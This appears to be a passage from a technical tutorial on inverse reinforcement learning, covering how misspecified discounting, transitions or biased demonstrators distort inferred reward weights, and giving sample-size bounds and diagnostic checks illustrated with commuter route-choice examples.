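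Their explanation uses potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go from start to finish directly or through a middle state. A new reward adds 900 to the old one for reaching the middle state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two changes cancel, so the agent behaves identically under the old and new rewards. With a discount factor of 0.91, going through the middle state is worth 10 units less under the new reward. An analyst who wrongly assumes 0.91 will infer the same reward whichever of the two the agent has, and the inferred reward can't be close to both.

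Their example for transitions is a grid on which an agent sometimes slips. For instance, moving right might take the agent straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so they can't be told apart from the agent's behaviour. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

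These examples depend on rewards that can change freely from place to place. An analyst whose reward depends only on minutes and dollars can't add 900 at one junction and subtract 1,000 at the next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may remove the counterexamples, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

For linear rewards, if the best-fitting weights are finite and the curvature matrix has no flat directions, the weights change smoothly with the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities, so a small enough error in either has a small effect. If the commuter believes that roadworks occur one time in five instead of one in four, the fitted weight on dollars is −0.26 instead of −0.20. How small the error must be depends on the curvature, and in a nearly flat direction even a modest error can change the weights a lot.

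Hong and colleagues were more optimistic, although they too began with a bad case. They proved that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead the analyst to a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The person follows the exponential rule, except that when θ is almost 0 she hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. An analyst who sees a single choice of 1 then infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0. The interval can be so small that the person's behaviour is practically the same as the model's. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be at exactly the actions the analyst happens to observe.

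Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downward by at least some amount c in every direction. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where KL is the average divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's, both calculated with the true weights. This is reassuring if c is not too small. The unrecorded bonus on route B produces a divergence of only 0.10, but c is about 0.04 over the relevant range, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 4.8. The actual squared error is 2, since both weights are wrong by 1.

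The assumption can fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best action when a reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. The assumption can also fail for the MCE model itself, whose action likelihood is generally not concave when transitions are random. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving the assumption largely unexamined. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

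Hong and colleagues, also in 2022, tested less contrived biases. In three 8-by-4 gridworlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous path to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred goal reward grew gradually with the divergence.

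The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded ten people playing it, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate.

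These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The experiments therefore could not reveal errors in the relative sizes of unknown weights, or cases where two weights can change together with little effect on the likelihood. The bounds for specific biases are also very loose. In the gridworlds, with five actions and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities.

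More recent work has mainly clarified what the estimate converges to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 guarantees hold for a misspecified model, but they concern the distance to the best-fitting weights. Up to constant factors, the fitted model's divergence from the demonstrator is at most the smallest achievable divergence plus a term that shrinks with more trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study transferring rewards to new environments and assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's rule of behaviour.

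### Good predictions from wrong weights

A defender of the method can reply that the best-fitting weights give the model's best predictions, as measured by log-probability. For a navigation company, it hardly matters whether a large positive reward on a road segment comes from drivers' tastes or from an error in the map. The model can also accurately predict the route of the commuter who doesn't know about the roadworks, even though its weight on dollars is wrong.

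This defence works as long as nothing changes. Suppose the city finishes the roadworks. The commuter never knew about them, so she still takes the toll bridge on 60% of trips. The fitted model predicts that the toll bridge's share will fall to 39%, because it attributes her earlier use of the free bridge to a strong dislike of tolls. Similarly, if the driver with the hidden bonus on route A no longer has to pay the toll on route B, the model predicts that B's share will rise from 42% to 59%, but it actually rises to 67%.

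Wrong weights matter even more when the goal is to estimate the weights. If a transport economist reports that travel time is worth 21 cents per minute instead of 50, a city could reject a worthwhile road, and accurate route predictions would not reveal the mistake.

### Checking the model

Held-out action likelihood is the most direct check. The analyst fits the weights on some of the trajectories and calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to the actions in the rest. This average is low for any demonstrator who varies a lot, so the analyst compares it with a benchmark. For policy A, the MCE model averages −1.284 per trip, while a simple table of past route shares approaches −1.089 once it has enough data. The gap of 0.195 is the model's divergence from the true behaviour. On a large map, where few trips repeat, a model with a more flexible reward can serve as the benchmark.

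The analyst can also compare the model's predictions with the data on statistics that the fit was not required to match. The model predicts that 12% of the commuter's trips will take more than 35 minutes. The true share is zero under policy A and 30% under policy B, so a few dozen trips would usually reveal the mismatch in either case. It helps to choose statistics that matter for the intended use, such as the frequency of late arrivals.

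Variances are convenient to compare because the curvature matrix H already contains the variances the model predicts when transitions are deterministic and the temperature is 1. If the model is right, H should match the covariance matrix of the recorded feature totals, apart from sampling error.

| | Variance of minutes | Covariance of minutes and dollars | Variance of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
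| Fitted model | 45 | −7.2 | 2.16 |
| Policy A | 21 | −3.6 | 2.16 |
| Policy B | 81 | −12.6 | 2.16 |

With 100 trips, the standard error of the model's 45 is about 5, so the difference is clear for both policies. The analyst should compare the whole matrices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a one-number summary, the trace of the recorded covariance matrix times the inverse of H. Under these conditions, the trace equals the number of weights when the model is right. Here it equals 2 for all three rows, so it would not reveal the problem.

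Variances can also reveal that demonstrators with different weights were pooled. If each person has a weight of 3 or 0 and makes ten choices, the number of times a person picks the first option has a variance of 6.6 across people, whereas the pooled model predicts 2.0. With only one choice per person, the two variances would be equal, because the average share would determine both.

When transitions are random, H leaves out the variation they cause, so it can differ from the recorded variance even if the model is right. The analyst can instead simulate trips from the fitted model and compare their variance with the recorded variance.

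None of these three checks would detect the hidden bonus on one of the three routes or the commuter's ignorance of the roadworks, because in both cases the fitted model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. To detect either problem, the analyst has to observe the same demonstrator in a second environment and fit the weights again.

| Hidden problem | Change in the environment | First fit | Second fit |
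|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on route A | Route B loses its toll | −0.33 per km, −0.67 per toll | −0.50 per km, −0.83 per toll |
| Bonus on route B | Route B loses its toll | −2 per km, −2 per toll | −1.5 per km, −1.5 per toll |
| Unknown roadworks | Roadworks end | −0.1 per minute, −0.48 per dollar | −0.1 per minute, −0.2 per dollar |

A correct model would give the same weights both times. In the second row, both weights shrink by a quarter, which an analyst could easily mistake for a rise in the driver's temperature. The differences can also be hard to detect. With the bonus on route A, the first fit predicts a 59% share for route B without its toll. The true share is 67%, and the analyst would need about 160 trips before that gap reached two standard errors.

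A prediction can fail in the second environment even if the model of behaviour is right, because the original data may not have determined the weights that matter there. Passing the test is not conclusive either, since the new fit will repeat the old error if the toll-free roads in the second city also have the better views.

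## How fast do the estimates improve as demonstrations accumulate?

A difference between the weights fitted in two environments is evidence of a problem only if it is larger than chance would explain. The driver with three routes and weights of −1 on both kilometres and tolls takes route B on 57.6% of trips in the long run, but the share in a given 100 trips will be a little different, and so will the fitted weights.

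### Standard errors

The recorded averages f̃ are sample means, so they approach the demonstrator's true feature expectations f⋆ as the number of trajectories n grows. If the curvature matrix H has no flat directions and finite weights can match f⋆, the fitted weights θ̂ also approach the best-fitting weights θ⋆, which means θ̂ is a consistent estimate of θ⋆.

The size of the error depends on the curvature. A small change in the weights changes the model's feature expectations by H times that change. Fitting makes these expectations equal to f̃, so

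θ̂ − θ⋆ ≈ H⁻¹(f̃ − f⋆).

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals on a single trajectory. (From here on, Σ stands for this matrix and not for a sum.) The averages of n independent trajectories have covariance Σ/n, so the covariance of the fitted weights is approximately

H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n,

and their errors approach a normal distribution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take this formula from classical statistics as the starting point for their own results.

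If the model is right, transitions are deterministic, and the temperature is 1, then Σ equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n. For the three routes, Σ and H both have diagonal entries of 1.01 and off-diagonal entries of −0.89. The table shows the resulting standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance).

| Trips | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of their ratio |
|---|---|---|
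| 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

A hundred times as many trips make the error ten times smaller. The ratio of the two weights is about twice as precise as either weight because their errors have a correlation of 0.88. A sample that makes her seem too averse to kilometres usually also makes her seem too averse to tolls, so most of the error cancels in the ratio.

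Ratios are not always this precise. For the commuter with four routes, the weight on dollars is −0.147, and its standard error after 100 trips is 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to +0.05, so the data are only weak evidence that she minds tolls. Her estimated exchange rate of 58 cents per minute is very imprecise because this weight is its denominator. It would take about 730 trips for the standard error to fall to a quarter of the weight.

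Many statistical programs would report H⁻¹/n, which is wrong if the demonstrator does not follow the model. The commuter's policies A, B and C all lead to the same fitted weights, but how much those weights vary from sample to sample depends on the policy.

| True behaviour | Standard error per minute, 100 trips | Standard error per dollar, 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C (the model is right) | 0.022 | 0.100 |
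| Policy A | 0.022 | 0.123 |
| Policy B | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The simple formula gives the first row in all three cases. The analyst can get the right answer by estimating Σ from the covariance of the recorded feature totals and using the full formula.

The formula also requires independent trajectories, and trips by the same person usually aren't independent if people have different preferences. The analyst should then treat all of a person's choices as one trajectory. If half of a group have a weight of 3, the other half have a weight of 0 and each person makes ten choices, the variance across people is 6.6, while the pooled model predicts 2.0. The true standard error is therefore √(6.6/2.0), or 1.8, times the one that treats every choice as independent.

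### A guarantee for finite samples

The normal approximation describes large samples but does not show how large a sample has to be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give bounds that hold for a finite number of trajectories. They assume a fixed number of steps, known transition probabilities and temperature, and independent trajectories. The reward is linear, with a limit on the length of θ. The vector of feature totals from any step onward has length at most B. The loss must have positive curvature in every direction, and λ⋆ is the smallest curvature at the best-fitting weights.

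The demonstrator does not have to follow the exponential rule or visit every state with some minimum probability. An earlier guarantee by the same two researchers, from 2024, did require that minimum probability, which few drivers would meet on a network like Pittsburgh's, with 300,000 road segments.

The central quantity is the effective dimension,

d⋆ = tr(ΣH⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. It compares the noise in the recorded feature totals with the curvature that turns this noise into errors in the weights. If the model is right and transitions are deterministic, d⋆ is the number of weights, d, times the temperature. In the group of people who each make ten choices, there is only one weight but d⋆ is 3.3.

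The theorem measures the error in the weights by

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖²_H = (θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ⋆),

which counts an error more heavily if it changes behaviour more. For the three routes, making both weights 0.2 too low gives a squared error of 0.010. Making one 0.2 too low and the other 0.2 too high gives 0.15, because the predicted route shares then change much more.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors, this squared error is at most

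ε = d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λ⋆n²).

The fitted model's divergence from the demonstrator exceeds the smallest achievable divergence by at most ε/β, again up to a constant. The second term of ε soon becomes negligible, so both errors shrink in proportion to d⋆/n. For large samples, classical theory gives averages of d⋆/n for the squared error and d⋆/(2βn) for the excess divergence. For a commuter who follows policy A, the excess divergence after 100 trips is about 0.01. The model's misfit contributes 0.195, so recording more trips would improve the predictions only slightly.

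The bounds apply only when n is large enough. The condition is

n ≥ constant × B_A log(1/δ) × max(B_A d⋆/β, B) / (βλ⋆),

where B_A is the largest possible length of the feature advantages added up over a trajectory. In the three-route example, B_A is 4.24 and λ⋆ is 0.12. With the constants in the proof and a probability of 95%, the condition requires about 22,000 trips. This is very cautious. After 100 trips the driver has usually taken each of the less common routes about 21 times, so the normal approximation should already be reasonable.

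Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without the condition, but its constants are worse. If the weights have a length of at most 2, its upper bound on the squared error after 100 trips is about 1,700, even though any two such sets of weights differ by at most about 30 on the same scale. The theorems are so loose that they are more useful for showing what the error depends on than for planning how much data to collect.

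### Why the bound shrinks like 1/n

The proof relies on a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how quickly the curvature can change as the weights change. For example, when two options differ by one unit of a single feature and the first has probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). Its rate of change is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is never larger in size than the curvature, so moving the weight by 1 changes the curvature by a factor of at most e. In general, the weights must move at least β/B_A before the curvature can change by that factor. This distance is 0.24 for the three routes.

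Without such a limit, the loss might become almost flat a short distance from its minimum, and a small error in the averages could then move the fitted weights very far. The sample-size condition makes it likely that the fitted weights are close enough to θ⋆ for the curvature at θ⋆ to predict well how far such an error moves them.

Earlier guarantees were weaker. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, results published between 2007 and 2023 bounded the excess loss by a term proportional to 1/√n, which also grew with the square of the number of steps. The improvement comes from the inequality

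excess loss ≤ (θ̂ − θ⋆) · (f̃ − f⋆).

The excess loss is at most the product of the error in the weights and the error in the feature averages. With n trajectories, the error in the averages shrinks like 1/√n. Since the weights have a limited length, the product shrinks at least that fast. The new proof shows that the error in the weights also shrinks like 1/√n, so the product shrinks like 1/n. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about twice as many trajectories, rather than up to four times as many under the old bound. The standard errors of the weights still shrink only like 1/√n, since the 1/n rate applies to their squares.

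No method can improve on this rate when the model is right and transitions are deterministic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough n, any method has a squared error of at least cβd/n with probability at least one half for some true weights arbitrarily close to any chosen point. The proof constructs at least 8ᵈ candidate weight vectors. They are far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the right one, but they produce such similar behaviour that no method can reliably do so from n trajectories.

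The upper and lower bounds depend on n and d in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, but their constants differ. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, and the average squared error of feature matching, βd/n, is about 7,000 times the lower bound. Classical theory closes this gap for large samples, because H⁻¹/n is then the smallest covariance any well-behaved estimator can achieve at a temperature of 1.

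The paper contains no experiments, and its authors write that empirical work is needed to see how the results carry over to practical problems. Experiments showing how many trajectories are enough in typical applications would be especially useful, since the theoretical condition is so conservative.

### The cost of random transitions

With random transitions, Σ includes variation that the demonstrator did not choose, but H does not. Suppose a person either adds 1 to a feature total or leaves it unchanged, choosing each option with equal probability. Chance then adds or subtracts 2, also with equal probability.

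The choice has a variance of 0.25, which is also the curvature H. Chance adds a variance of 4, so Σ is 4.25. For feature matching, the variance of the fitted weight is

Σ/(H²n) = 4.25/(0.0625n) = 68/n.

Action likelihood uses only the recorded choices and has a variance of 1/(0.25n), or 4/n. Feature matching therefore has 17 times the variance, and d⋆ is 17 even though there is only one weight. After 100 trajectories, the standard errors are 0.82 and 0.20. The analyst would need 1,700 trajectories to make feature matching as precise as action likelihood is with 100. (About 1.5% of samples of 100 would have an average outside the range from 0 to 1, so feature matching would give no finite weight at all.)

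The penalty is usually smaller than this. For the commuter with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar who meets roadworks on one in four trips over the free bridge, d⋆ is 3.7 instead of 2. After 100 trips, the standard error of her per-minute weight is 0.038 with feature matching and 0.023 with action likelihood. For her per-dollar weight, the standard errors are 0.23 and 0.15.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the effective dimension into two parts. The demonstrator's choices contribute βd if she follows the model. The rest comes from the randomness of the transitions, which affects feature matching but not action likelihood. They also prove a finite-sample guarantee for action likelihood that holds for any number of trajectories. It bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and is at most 2. If the model is wrong, the guarantee depends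 on the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under the model, and this ratio can be infinite.

The guarantee applies to the weights with the highest likelihood, but a search may not find them because maximizing the likelihood is generally a non-convex problem when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this case, even for small problems.

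In classical statistics, one Newton step on the likelihood is enough to reach the large-sample precision of maximum likelihood, provided that the model is right and the error in the starting weights shrinks like 1/√n. Feature matching provides such starting weights. The result doesn't establish how many trajectories this takes, and with too few, the step could make the estimate worse.

### Estimated transition probabilities

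So far the analyst has known the transition probabilities exactly. In practice they often have to estimate them, and this adds a second source of error. Take the driver who chooses the 20-minute main road on 60% of trips and otherwise a side road that takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed. If the analyst estimates the chance of a jam as q, the side road seems to take 30q − 10 minutes longer on average, so the fitted weight is

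θ = −log(60/40)/(30q − 10).

With the correct q of 0.5, the weight is −0.081 per minute. If q is estimated as 0.4, the weight is −0.20, and if it is estimated as 0.6, the weight is −0.051. The weight is very sensitive to q because the two roads take almost equally long on average.

If the analyst estimates q from 100 other days of traffic records, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, which alone adds an error of about 0.024 to the weight. Recording 10,000 of the driver's trips instead of 100 would reduce the error due to her choices from 0.041 to 0.004, but the 0.024 would remain until the analyst collected more traffic records.

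The analyst could also estimate q from the driver's own trips. This is less precise than knowing q, but it makes feature matching more reliable.

| What the analyst does with 100 trips | Standard error per minute |
|---|---|
| Uses the known jam probability and action likelihood | 0.041 |
| Estimates the jam probability from her side-road trips | 0.056 |
| Uses the known jam probability and feature matching | 0.163 |

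The second row applies to both methods, because they give the same weights when the model's transition probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. The driver's good and bad luck then average out exactly. If 22 of her 40 trips on the side road hit jams, the estimated jam probability is 0.55, which gives a weight of −0.062. Feature matching with the known probability gave +0.016.

This trick has its own risk. If she met 13 jams or fewer, the side road would appear faster. The analyst would then conclude that she likes spending time on the road, because she chose the apparently slower road more often.

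### Demonstrators who rarely make mistakes

Near-perfect behaviour contains little information about the size of the weights. In a choice between two options that differ only by one unit of a feature, the weight is the log-odds of choosing the better option. If the demonstrator chooses that option with probability p, the standard error of the weight estimated from n choices is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows quickly as p approaches 1. The table shows what to expect from 100 choices.

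| True weight | Expected mistakes | Standard error | Error relative to the weight | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | – | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 0.21 | 41% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.23 | 23% | almost 0 |
| 2.4 | 8.3 | 0.36 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 19% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 34% | 78% |

(With a weight of 0 neither option is better, so the "mistakes" in the first row are just choices of the second option.)

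The relative error is smallest when the weight is about 2.4 and the demonstrator picks the worse option about 8% of the time. With more noise, the standard error falls, but the weight falls by a larger proportion. With less noise, the analyst sees too few mistakes to estimate their rate precisely.

The estimate in the last row is even less reliable than its standard error suggests. In 78% of samples of 100 choices, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, so no finite weight maximizes the likelihood. One mistake gives a weight of log(99/1), or 4.6, and more mistakes give lower weights, so no finite estimate is close to the true value of 6.

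The sample-size condition has the same problem because it depends on λ⋆, which is the curvature p(1 − p). With the constants in the proof and a probability of 95%, the condition requires about 300 choices at even odds and 30,000 at a weight of 6.

The analyst can get more information from a skilled demonstrator by offering harder choices, between options that are closer in total reward. The difference in total reward is the weight times the difference in the feature. If the weight is 6, options that differ by 0.4 units have log-odds of 2.4, and the relative error after 100 choices falls from 34% to 15%. If a driver almost always takes the shorter of two routes, the analyst can observe her on pairs of routes that are closer in length.

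### Is it better to copy the policy directly?

Behavioural cloning fits the demonstrator's action probabilities directly, without estimating a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their bound with Foster, Block and Misra's 2024 results for cloning. With cloning, the squared Hellinger distance also shrinks like 1/n if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and isn't too complex. If the policy is log-linear in d features, the rate is d/n, the same as for a linear reward with d weights and deterministic transitions.

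IRL's estimates therefore don't generally improve faster than cloning's, even though IRL uses information about the environment that cloning ignores. The better method is the one whose model describes the demonstrator accurately with fewer parameters. Ziebart and colleagues' Pittsburgh model had 22 weights. A table of probabilities for every move would need about 600,000 numbers for each destination, because there are 900,000 possible moves from 300,000 road segments and the probabilities on each segment add up to one.

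If the linear reward is wrong, a flexible policy cloned from the demonstrations can still predict better. In large samples, fitting a correct model with k parameters to n trips adds about k/(2n) to the divergence from the demonstrator. Suppose the best linear reward with two weights has a divergence of 0.195, and a policy with 100 parameters can match the demonstrator exactly. The two methods predict equally well when the error from the policy's 98 extra parameters, 98/(2n), equals 0.195, which happens at about 250 trips. With more trips, cloning predicts better.

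Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to IRL with β log π as the reward, even when transitions are random.

IRL has a clearer advantage when the goal is to earn reward rather than to reproduce every action. If the true reward is linear in the features, an imitator only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the loss in reward shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a term due to the entropy bonus. This can work even when the demonstrator's exact behaviour is too hard to learn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, cloning and similar methods that ignore the dynamics make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. IRL avoids this by planning with the dynamics, as long as the reward is in fact linear in the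 features.

### Rewards without a linear form

In other recent work, Belomestny and colleagues first fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then use their least-squares rule to select a reward. Their data are one long sequence of dependent states and actions instead of many independent trajectories. They bound the error in the policy and show how it carries over to the selected reward. When the transition probabilities are unknown, their bound separates the error in the policy from the errors of approximating the transitions and of computing the solution step by step.

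Estimating a reward that can be any sufficiently smooth function of the state takes much more data than estimating a linear one. In typical problems of this kind, the squared error for a function of ten variables with two derivatives shrinks like n^(−2/7), where n is the sample size. Halving that error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with twice as much for a linear reward.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* constructs confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as how much more reward the demonstrator would get from one policy than from another. The analyst can calculate this difference by treating log π as the reward. The true reward differs from log π only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount when the policies start from the same states.

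Suppose a commuter really follows policy C, and the analyst compares always taking the toll bridge and the ring road with always taking the free bridge and the ring road. The first plan has a value of log 0.6 + log 0.7 and the second log 0.4 + log 0.7, so the first is better by 0.41. The analyst can calculate this without the weights on minutes and dollars, which give the same answer.

The analyst can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The paper adds a correction that removes the main effect of these errors. Under its conditions, the final estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n, and its large-sample variance is the smallest possible. The confidence intervals also account for uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Intervals for reward coefficients require a normalisation, such as giving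 one action a reward of zero in every state.

This method does not require a linear reward, but it still assumes that the demonstrator follows the exponential rule with a known discount factor. It also requires every action to have at least some minimum probability, so near-perfect demonstrators are difficult for it too.

### What more demonstrations cannot repair

Some errors remain however many trips the analyst records.

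| Problem | True weights | Weights with unlimited trips |
|---|---|---|
| Route A has an unrecorded bonus of 1 | −1 per km, −1 per toll | −0.33 per km, −0.67 per toll |
| The temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1 | −1 per km, −1 per toll | −0.5 per km, −0.5 per toll |
| Kilometres and tolls always add up to 4 | −1 per km, −2 per toll | +0.5 per km, −0.5 per toll |
| The analyst keeps an L2 penalty of 0.01 | −1 per km, −1 per toll | −0.92 per km, −0.92 per toll |
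| The analyst puts the chance of a jam at 0.4 instead of 0.5 | −0.081 per minute | −0.20 per minute |

(The third row assumes gradient descent from zero.)

The penalty is the easiest problem to fix because the analyst can reduce it as the data grow. If it shrinks faster than 1/√n, its effect eventually becomes small compared with the standard error. The other problems require different information, such as a new feature, an independent measurement of the temperature, a map with other routes, or better traffic records.

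A larger sample can make these errors harder to notice, because the confidence intervals shrink around the wrong values. With the hidden bonus on route A, the 95% interval for the toll weight after 100 trips runs from −1.13 to −0.21, which includes the true value of −1. After 10,000 trips it runs from −0.71 to −0.62, which excludes the true value and is centered on an estimate about a third too small in magnitude.
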